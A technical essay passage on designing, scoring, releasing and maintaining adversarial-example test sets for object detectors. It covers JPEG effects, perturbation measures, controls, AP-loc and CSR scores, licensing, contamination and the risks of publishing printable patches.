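JPEG compression is harsher. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. As *Feature Distillation* (2018) explains, rounding can remove a perturbation smaller than the step, but it can also enlarge it. Suppose the step is 10. If the attack raises a value from 30 to 34, rounding returns it to 30. If the attack raises a value from 33 to 37, the result is 40 instead of 30, so a change of 4 becomes a change of 10.

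*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) used 1,000 ImageNet photographs to measure the net effect of compression on a classifier. The table shows the share of photographs the classifier labeled correctly after compression. The first column gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) between the attacked image and its compressed copy, and a lower value means heavier compression.

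| PSNR after JPEG | One step, ε = 5 | One step, ε = 10 | One step, ε = 20 | BIM, ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 dB | 36.9% | 26.0% | 28.3% | 3.1% |
| 28 dB | 50.2% | 31.9% | 28.3% | 22.9% |
| 25 dB | 49.9% | 45.7% | 31.7% | 45.2% |
| 23 dB | 37.9% | 41.5% | 36.1% | 39.3% |

Mild compression had little effect on BIM, but moderate compression raised the classifier's accuracy from 3.1% to 45.2%. At the heaviest setting, accuracy falls again in three of the four columns, presumably because the photographs themselves have lost too much detail. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) likewise found that JPEG compression often reversed small one-step perturbations but not larger ones.

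There is less evidence on detectors. In *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization* (2018), a Faster R-CNN found 0.5% of the faces in attacked images. Compressing the images at a typical quality of 75% raised this to only 5%, although the detector found most faces when the compression quality was very low.

The builder should therefore release the images in a lossless format such as PNG and compute every published score from the saved files. A JPEG copy is still a useful check, because many images reach a detector in that form. It also suits segmentation because, as Arnab and colleagues note for a group of transformations that includes JPEG, compression doesn't move pixels, so the labels need no adjustment.

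### Measuring the perturbation

Setting epsilon to the same number in EBAD, CAA and OSFD doesn't produce perturbations of the same size, because each attack applies it differently. Winter and colleagues measured the finished images by maximum change, ℓ₂ norm, the visibility measure LPIPS, and SSIM (structural similarity), which compares brightness, contrast and structure. Identical images have an SSIM of 1 and an LPIPS of 0.

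| Attack and setting | Maximum change | ℓ₂ norm | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 10.0 | 4,224 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| OSFD from Faster R-CNN, ε = 5 | 7.0 | 7,708 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| OSFD from YOLOv3, ε = 5 | 7.0 | 8,256 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| PhantomSponges, ε = 70 | 90.0 | 9,746 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 30.0 | 12,339 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
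| EBAD, ε = 50 | 50.0 | 20,282 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

With an epsilon of 10, CAA's maximum change to a pixel value averages 43.5 and EBAD's never exceeds 10, yet the two attacks are almost equally visible as measured by LPIPS. OSFD also has a low maximum change, but its LPIPS reaches 0.20 (0.19 in the paper's text), though part of that may come from blur caused by resizing its images back to their original dimensions.

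Across these eight rows, the ℓ₂ norm has a rank correlation of 0.98 with LPIPS, compared with about 0.5 for the maximum change. Eight averages are not much evidence, and several come from one attack at different strengths.

Chow and colleagues' figures for Faster R-CNN show the same pattern. R-AP's largest change to a pixel value was 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, and TOG's was 0.031. But R-AP's images were closer to the originals by SSIM (0.994 against 0.862), because R-AP altered about half of the pixel values, most of them slightly, while TOG altered nearly all of them.

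A maximum change is still worth enforcing, since it is easy to check and the definition of robustness within a budget depends on it. But the ℓ₂ norm and LPIPS should also be recorded for each image, because averages hide large differences between images. CAA at an epsilon of 30 has a mean LPIPS of 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so some of its images look nearly clean and others are plainly distorted. Winter and colleagues could hardly see perturbations with an average LPIPS below 0.2 and noticed artefacts above 0.3, but this is their own impression rather than the result of a test with viewers.

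### Controls

Low scores on attacked images can have dull causes, and different controls exclude different ones.

| Control | What it shares with the attacked image | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph, resized | Dimensions | Lost resolution |
| Gaussian noise | Roughly the size of the perturbation | Sensitivity to noise in general |
| Shuffled perturbation | Every value in the perturbation | The size of the perturbation alone |
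| Mirrored perturbation | Every value and the texture | A texture that would do harm anywhere |

Gaussian noise is simple to add, but a poorly chosen strength distorts the comparison with adversarial perturbations. AOCO's noise was stronger than its perturbations. Random noise "within the same budget" can instead be too weak. Noise spread evenly between −8 and 8 has a root mean square of 4.6, while an attack like PGD pushes many values close to the limit, so its root mean square can approach 8. Setting every value to +8 or −8 at random would match such an attack more closely.

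Xie and colleagues' shuffled perturbations avoid this choice, because rearranging the rows and columns leaves the maximum change and the ℓ₂ norm unchanged. But besides altering the adversarial pattern, shuffling moves strong changes away from the objects and breaks smooth areas into fine grain, which resizing then removes. A smooth perturbation could therefore pass this test partly because the detector's resizing had weakened the shuffled control.

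Flipping the perturbation from left to right before adding it would address the second problem, because the texture stays the same. No set described so far includes this control. If the flipped perturbation did as much harm as the original, the attack would work mainly because its texture is generally disruptive, and its effect would depend little on what the photograph shows.

### Scores

A builder can separate the failures that mAP mixes together by adding two scores from Winter and colleagues. AP-loc is average precision with all classes merged. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of true objects that the detector both finds and names correctly. To compute CSR, the grader takes the most confident box that overlaps each true object with an IoU above 0.5 and checks its class. CSR ignores boxes that match no object.

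Winter and colleagues describe CSR as independent of localisation failures, but a missed object lowers it just as a mislabelled one does. Dividing by the number of objects found, instead of the total, would isolate labelling errors. Suppose a detector finds and correctly labels all 100 objects in a set of clean images, and three attacks each change one thing.

| Attack | AP-loc | CSR | Share of found objects named correctly |
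|---|---|---|---|
| Hides 40 objects | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Relabels 40 objects | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Adds 100 phantom boxes, all more confident than the true ones | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The relabelling does not affect AP-loc, and the phantom boxes do not affect CSR. If the phantom boxes all had lower confidence scores than every true box, they would not affect AP-loc either, so a count of false boxes per image is also necessary.

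The measured results are consistent with this. EBAD, which only relabels, lowered YOLOv3's AP-loc by 19.5% and its CSR by 51.0%. OSFD lowered AP-loc to 5.2% and CSR to 25.6%. YOLOv3 therefore still found and named a quarter of the objects, but its precision over that quarter averaged at most about 20% (5.2/25.6), so false boxes far outnumbered correct ones. Some of these false boxes may be second labels on a real object. Detectors often suppress duplicates separately for each class, so a dog boxed as both "dog" and "cat" yields a false positive when the grader merges the classes. Suppressing duplicates across all classes before scoring would remove this effect from AP-loc.

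In Winter and colleagues' published table of AP-loc and CSR scores, the rows for FCOS and for Mask R-CNN with Swin-T are identical in every column, although the two detectors have quite different mAP scores. The Mask R-CNN row is probably the wrong one, because its clean AP-loc of 81.6% is below that detector's mAP of 86.9%, while AP-loc is higher than mAP for all the other detectors. That row is unreliable until the researchers confirm it.

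#### Absolute and relative drops

Researchers can report a drop in mAP in points or as a percentage of the original score. The two measures can rank models differently, as they do for SSD512 and EfficientDet on AOCO.

| | SSD512 | EfficientDet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean mAP | 29.3 | 53.9 |
| Noise control | 24.9 | 48.6 |
| AOCO | 14.6 | 35.0 |
| Points lost from clean | 14.7 | 18.9 |
| Share lost from clean | 50.2% | 35.1% |
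| Points lost from control | 10.3 | 13.6 |
| Share lost from control | 41.4% | 28.0% |

SSD512 seems more robust when the loss is measured in points, but EfficientDet seems more robust when it is measured as a share of the baseline score. The two measures still disagree when the control is used as the baseline. Weak detectors have fewer points to lose (one that starts at 10 cannot lose 15), so measuring in points favours them. Measuring by share favours accurate detectors if an attack tends to remove a similar number of points from every model, as AOCO nearly does.

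The attacked score itself matters most to someone choosing a detector to deploy, and EfficientDet's is 20 points higher. A researcher who wants to know whether a design change improved robustness should compare models with similar clean scores, where the two measures agree. Publishing the clean, control and attacked scores lets readers calculate whichever drop they need.

### A specification for a new set

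The following design is for object detection and instance segmentation with COCO's 80 classes. The particular numbers are judgements, each chosen to address a problem in earlier test sets or experiments.

| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 2,000 from COCO's validation set, all kept whether or not the attack succeeds |
| Surrogates | Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, YOLOv3 with DarkNet-53, DINO with Swin-L |
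| Attacks | OSFD on each surrogate separately; a relabelling attack and a hiding attack on all three together, with balanced losses and no queries |
| Budgets | Maximum change of 8 and of 16, checked on the saved file; ℓ₂ norm and LPIPS recorded for each image |
| Size and format | The photograph's own dimensions, 8-bit PNG |
| Detectors for choosing attacks | FCOS with ResNet-50, Mask R-CNN with Swin-T |
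| Detectors for the final check | YOLOX with CSPNet, EfficientDet, and one detector trained on other photographs |
| Controls | Shuffled and mirrored perturbations, which a script recreates from a published random seed |
| Scores | Box and mask mAP, AP-loc, CSR, share of found objects named correctly, false boxes per image |

Five versions of each photograph at two budgets make 20,000 attacked images. At the speeds Winter and colleagues measured on an older graphics card, generating the OSFD and relabelling images would take about 166 hours. It would probably take longer, because DINO is larger than any surrogate they timed. The hiding attack would add more time and also needs some development, since Winter and colleagues found no recent patch-free hiding attack with available code.

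Two budgets guard against a set that is too weak or too strong to separate models.

Before computing anything, the builder should write down what counts as acceptable transfer. One possible rule is that a batch must lower the mean mAP of the selection detectors by at least ten points more than the shuffled control does. At least half of that gap should remain after resizing the saved images to 75% and 125% of their dimensions, and after JPEG compression at quality 75. The relabelling batch is the most likely to fail, because CAA and EBAD had little effect on most unseen detectors even at an epsilon of 30. The builder can still release a failed batch, marked as weak, but should not count it towards an overall score.

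Suppose a new detector has a box mAP of 50 on the clean photographs and 48 on the shuffled control. At a budget of 8, it scores 35 on the OSFD images from Faster R-CNN, 37 on those from YOLOv3 and 18 on those from DINO. Reporting only the average of 30 would hide the most useful result, which is the low score on the DINO images. If the detector shares DINO's Swin-L backbone, that score may reflect its similarity to the surrogate, and the builder should note this beside the score. If it shares neither backbone nor pre-training with DINO, the low score is evidence of a weakness that the images from the two convolutional surrogates did not reveal.

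## Publishing, reusing and updating a test set

Once the images are final, the builder has to release them in a form that lets other groups reproduce the published scores. The scores also have to remain meaningful after developers have trained on the images and new kinds of detectors have appeared.

### What a release needs

A tester needs only the attacked images, their labels and the scoring code to compute an mAP, but needs more than these to work out what caused a low score.

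Testers can measure how much an attack lowers a model's score by comparing its results on the attacked images and on clean copies. The clean copies should have the same dimensions as the attacked images. This matters for AOCO because Chen and colleagues shrank the photographs. A tester who shrinks the originals with different software will get slightly different pixel values and cannot recover the exact perturbation.

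Attack code lets others check the images and make more of them if they also have the surrogate's exact weights. The UAE-RS repository, from IARAI (the Institute of Advanced Research in Artificial Intelligence), includes commands for training the surrogates. But a newly trained FCN-8s has different weights from the original, so an attack on it will produce different images. The repository does identify by number every photograph used for the segmentation images, such as 11, 15, 28, 30 and 34 for Vaihingen.

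Each image also needs a record of how it was made. The annotation file that Braunegg and colleagues published with APRICOT is a good example. It extends the COCO format, so COCO's scoring software can read it.

| List in the file | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Images | One entry per photograph, as in COCO |
| Annotations | A box for each object or patch, the viewing angle as three people judged it, and whether the card was bent |
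| Categories | COCO's classes, plus "adversarial patch" under number 12, which COCO leaves unused |
| Patches | The 60 patches, each with its shape, its intended class and the number of its surrogate |
| Models | Each surrogate's name, its backbone and a link to its weights |

If a detector reports a suitcase where the photograph shows a patch, the tester can look up the patch's entry to see whether "suitcase" was the intended class and whether the group computed the patch on that same detector. But the weights are in a separate collection, and if the link to them breaks, nobody can recompute the patches.

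Each patch in APRICOT appears in many photographs, so the dataset can describe it once. Most perturbations are specific to one image, so a set like AOCO needs a full entry for every image: the source photograph, the attack and its settings, the surrogates, any model the attacker queried, the random seed, and the size of the perturbation in the saved file. A checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, would show whether the file has since changed.

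APRICOT is split into development and test sets, each with three annotation files. One has boxes for the patches, another for ordinary COCO objects, and the third for both. With the COCO object boxes, testers can compute a normal mAP, which the patch boxes alone do not allow, and check whether a defence harms ordinary detection.

### Hosts and licences

The four sets differ in where their makers put the files and in what users may do with them.

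| Set | Where the files are | Licence | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOCO | GitHub repository | None named in the paper | No training part |
| UAE-RS | Google Drive and Baidu NetDisk, linked from GitHub | MIT for the code, academic use only for the data | No training part |
| APRICOT | Website of MITRE, an American research organisation | Apache 2.0 | Development and test |
| APDE | GitHub repository | MIT for the repository | 56,400 training and 37,600 test images |

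Braunegg and colleagues' website was still online in June 2026, more than six years after the APRICOT paper. The other three sets are on GitHub, Google Drive or Baidu, where files last only as long as the account holder keeps them, so anyone planning work around these sets should test the download first.

A permanent identifier helps only if it leads to the files. *UAE-RS dataset* (Xu and Ghamisi, 2024) has a catalogue record with a DOI, a permanent reference number for publications and data, but the record contains no files and links back to GitHub. If the download links fail, the DOI will lead only to a description of the images. An archive that stores the files itself would be safer.

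#### Altered copies of COCO photographs

Lau and colleagues note that COCO's photographs came from Flickr. The photographers own the rights, and COCO's annotation files give a licence for each photograph, usually a Creative Commons licence. Some of these licences forbid commercial use, some require altered copies to carry the same licence, and some forbid sharing altered copies.

An adversarial image is an altered copy in the ordinary sense, although it is less clear how the law would treat an invisible change. AOCO uses all 5,000 validation photographs, so it very likely includes some whose licences forbid altered copies. A cautious builder would use only photographs whose licences permit changes and name the photographer in each image's record. An MIT licence on the repository does not solve the problem, because the builder cannot grant rights that others hold. APRICOT avoids most of these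 problems because volunteers took its photographs for the project.

### Images, perturbations or code

A builder could release only the perturbations, which users would add to their own copies of the photographs. This avoids redistributing the photographs, but users have to rebuild every image exactly. Different programs can decode the same JPEG file into slightly different pixel values, so the builder should publish a checksum for each rebuilt image. A perturbation also partly reflects the photograph it was made for. Chen and colleagues describe RAD's perturbations as clearly structured and concentrated on the most distinctive parts of the image.

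Patches suit this approach better. Pintor and colleagues designed ImageNet-Patch so that users can apply its patches to ImageNet photographs they already have. The ten patches contain 75,000 pixel values, whereas the 50,000 finished images would contain about 7.5 billion. Users still need the position and rotation of the patch in each image, or their scores will differ a little.

Releasing code gives users the most freedom. Lian and colleagues published their whole process for rendering and scoring simulated scenes, so others can add an attack or a detector. But code stops working soonest, because it depends on other software. The best release contains both images and code where the licences allow. Published scores should come from the stored images, and people can use the code to check or extend them.

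### When the labels change: NAO

NAO's labels have changed since 2021, though its photographs hardly have. In the full paper, Lau and colleagues count 7,934 images and 9,943 objects, and report that EfficientDet-D7's mAP is 74.5% lower on NAO than on COCO. In the abstract for a workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they give 7,936 images, 13,604 objects and a drop of 68.3%, without explaining the difference.

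The 74.5% loss is relative, from an mAP of 53.4 on COCO to 13.6 on NAO. If the COCO score stayed at 53.4, a 68.3% loss would put mAP on NAO at about 16.9. The detector would then have gained more than three points on NAO without being changed.

Missing boxes are a likely reason. If a photograph shows three cups and the annotators boxed only one, a detector that finds all three gets two false positives. Adding the two missing boxes turns both into correct detections. Dataset Ninja, a catalogue of datasets, dates the version with 13,604 objects to 20 April 2022. Its counts are consistent with this explanation. The number of labelled people rose from 3,551 to 4,693 and the number of labelled cups from 1,366 to 2,257, so people and cups account for more than half of the added objects.

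Versions of a test set are easy to mix up. Dataset Ninja's page, for example, gives the new object count next to the old drop of 74.5%. It also reports that 62% of the images have no boxes, because they show nothing from COCO's 80 classes. Every detection in those images is a false positive, so scoring software that skips unlabelled images would give a much higher mAP.

A version number on the labels would prevent most of this confusion. Whenever the labels change, the builder should keep the old files available, list what changed, and score the original detectors again.

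### Training on the released images

Chen and colleagues offer AOCO for both testing and adversarial training, as Zheng and colleagues do with APDE. Training on such images can make a model more robust, but it also makes the model's score on similar images harder to interpret.

#### What APDE's 15.09% means

Zheng and colleagues say that APDE can improve existing defences by "15.09% AP@0.5". They retrained three patch-detecting defences and measured how well detectors then found people under seven attacks. The 15.09 is the mean gain, in percentage points, across the 21 combinations of defence and attack. Mean AP rose from 56.7% to 71.8%, a relative improvement of 27%.

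The table separates attacks in the training data from two that Zheng and colleagues held out. Each cell gives AP in per cent before and after retraining.

| Defence | Five attacks in the training data, mean | AdvCloak, held out | AdvTshirt, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 61.0 → 73.9 | 4.2 → 71.3 | 34.3 → 64.5 |
| Adyolo | 67.6 → 74.2 | 18.3 → 22.4 | 8.2 → 37.5 |
| NAPGuard | 76.2 → 85.6 | 52.2 → 73.2 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

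The average gain was 28.7 points on the held-out attacks and 9.6 on those in the training data. This is good evidence that the defences learned something general about patches, but the held-out attacks also left far more room for improvement. Even after retraining, mean AP was 56.6% on the held-out attacks, compared with 77.9% on the others. Adyolo barely improved against AdvCloak, while SAC gained 67 points, which alone contributed 3.2 points to the overall average gain of 15.09.

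APDE's official split doesn't provide a test on unfamiliar patches. Each patch has 1,000 images and the training part has 56,400, so at least one patch must be in both the training and test parts. Most likely every patch contributed 600 images to training and 400 to testing. To test on unfamiliar patches, a user has to remove whole attacks from the training part, as Zheng and colleagues did. This is easy because *Revisiting Adversarial Patch* (Zheng, 2025), the supplement to the APDE paper, lists which attacks ran on which detectors.

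#### Training on a mixture of attacks

In 2026, Winter and colleagues found that a detector trained on a mixture of OSFD and EBAD images resisted attacks better overall than one trained on either alone. Averaged over their eight sets of attacked images, YOLOv3's mAP was 69.7% after training on three parts OSFD to one part EBAD, 67.0% after OSFD alone and 64.1% after EBAD alone.

Two of the other attacks, CAA and PhantomSponges, were not in the mixture. The table gives YOLOv3's mAP in per cent on their images.

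| YOLOv3 fine-tuned on | CAA, ε = 30 | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 17.1 | 63.9 |
| OSFD | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 69.6 | 67.4 |
| The attack in the column heading | 66.3 | 73.0 |

On CAA images, training on the mixture worked better than training on CAA itself, but CAA closely resembles EBAD, with the same aim and the same surrogates. PhantomSponges works differently. On its images, training on the mixture gained only 3.5 points over training on clean images, while training on PhantomSponges gained 9.1.

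Mixing clean images into the attacked training set reduced robustness much more than it improved performance on clean images. When a quarter of the training images contained CAA perturbations, mAP on OSFD images was 23.0%, compared with 53.0% when all of them did. The score on clean images was about two points higher with the mixed set.

### Good scores without general robustness

Because PhantomSponges uses a single perturbation, a detector can learn to ignore it. After training on it, YOLOv3 scored 73.0% on PhantomSponges images, close to its 74.1% on clean ones, but only 27.3% on OSFD images and 36.2% on those from EBAD at an epsilon of 50. A test set made only with PhantomSponges would have made the detector look almost perfectly robust.

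Contamination, in which test material gets into the training data, can also happen by accident. Lau and colleagues took NAO's photographs from the OpenImages training set, so any detector trained on OpenImages was probably trained on them.

Keeping part of a test set private, the usual remedy, may not be enough. In Winter and colleagues' experiments, training on OSFD images raised YOLOv3's mAP on new OSFD images by about 61 points, even though the detectors had never seen the test photographs. A private split made with the same attack would have shown the same improvement. Such a split can reveal that a model has memorised particular images, but not that it has learned to handle a particular kind of perturbation.

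The private part should therefore contain different attacks as well as different photographs, and preferably different surrogates. The organisers should run the submitted models themselves, because sending out the images would soon make them public. This takes computing time and excludes companies that won't hand over a model, though they could let the organisers query the model online. Each private batch also becomes less useful over time, since developers learn a little from every score they receive. The organisers can publish the old batch when they replace it, so others can check the earlier results.

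A large public training split is little help if it leaves too few images for testing. Dataset Ninja's copy of NAO has 7,660 training images, 141 validation images and 134 test images, or fewer than two test images on average for each of COCO's 80 classes. Lau and colleagues intend NAO mainly as a test set, and scores on the whole dataset are more informative than scores on those 134 images.

### Do published examples help attackers?

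A perturbed photograph is little use to an attacker, because in most attacks the perturbation works only on that photograph. Attacking other images requires the attack code, which is already public for many of these attacks. A universal perturbation, such as the one in PhantomSponges, is easier to reuse, but the attacker must still be able to change the image before it reaches the detector.

Patches are a greater risk because anyone can print one. When Zheng and colleagues photographed people with printed patches, detection AP was about 60% at close range and 85% at nine metres. Each patch in APDE is also labelled with the detector it was made for, so an attacker who knows which detector a camera uses can pick a suitable patch. APRICOT's patches are less worrying because they seldom made even the surrogate detectors they were trained on predict the intended class.

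Defenders also benefit a good deal from a published test set. SAC had almost no effect against AdvCloak until it was retrained on APDE, after which it restored most detections. Yahn and colleagues argue that adversarial perturbations expose weaknesses in detection transformers and so motivate work on more robust ones. Attackers can study a public set to design patches unlike anything in it, but they could do that just as well by reading about the defences.

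The benefit of publishing seems clearly larger than the risk for perturbed photographs and for patches from attacks with public code. A new patch that works against a product in use is riskier to publish, because anyone with a printer could use it during the months the owner may need to respond. The builder should warn the owner first and delay releasing the patch, or share it only with researchers who apply for access.

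### Ageing and updates

If new detectors resemble the surrogates less and less, their scores on a fixed test set will rise even when they are no more robust. Winter and colleagues think this partly explains the good results of recent detectors such as YOLOX and DINO, because neither was a surrogate in their benchmark.

A small direct attack can show whether a test set is out of date. Suppose a new detector loses 5% of its mAP on the stored images. The tester then attacks the detector itself on 500 of the clean photographs, using 20 steps of PGD, which takes 10,000 gradient computations. If its mAP collapses, the stored images have become too weak to test detectors of that kind well. DINO with Swin-L would fail this check, given how badly it did when Jayasundara and colleagues attacked it directly.

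Adding images made on newer surrogates keeps a test set relevant for longer, but makes its scores harder to compare over time. Zheng and colleagues promise to keep adding attacks and defences to APDE, while AOCO has remained a single release. Suppose detector A scores 40 on the first version of a set, and the second version adds an equal number of images made on a newer surrogate. If A would score 20 on the new images, its overall score on the second version would be 30. A detector B that scores 35 on the second version would have a lower published score than A's 40, although it is five points better on the same images.

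Releasing a test set in fixed batches would combine the advantages of a fixed set and an updated one. The builder would never alter a batch after release, and would give each batch its own name, date and separately reported scores. The builder would also run a few older detectors on each new batch, so that readers can tell whether a new detector is more robust or has only faced easier images.
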